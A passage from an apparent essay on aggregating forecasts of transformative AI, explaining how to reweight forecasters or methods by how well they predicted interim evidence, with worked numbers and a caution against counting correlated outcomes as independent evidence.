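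That is too low, because it leaves the weights unchanged. The 60% forecaster had thought such evidence much more likely than the others had. If the evidence has a 36% chance of appearing when transformative AI is coming by 2036 and a 6% chance when it isn't, the three forecasters gave it 8.4%, 10.5% and 24%. Multiplying the old equal weights by these numbers and rescaling gives 20%, 24% and 56%, and the new average is 70%. Log-odds averages stay consistent without this step, since updating before or after combining gives the same 63%, but their weights then don't reflect how well each forecaster predicted the evidence.

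In November, the AI Futures Project did the same with its own model, keeping only the runs that matched METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up research. Forecasters can also apply this step to whole methods, if each one gave a probability for the interim result in advance. They can't down-weight a method this way if it produces only a date for transformative AI, which is a good reason to get predictions a year ahead from each method.

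It is easy to reweight forecasters too much after scoring them. On the four AI questions from 2022, the probabilities the experts gave to the actual outcomes, multiplied together, were about 65 times the superforecasters'. If the two groups started with equal weights, this would leave the superforecasters with under 2% of the weight. But all four results came from the same surprise, that language models improved faster than people expected, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. Counting them as one leaves the superforecasters with about a quarter of the weight.
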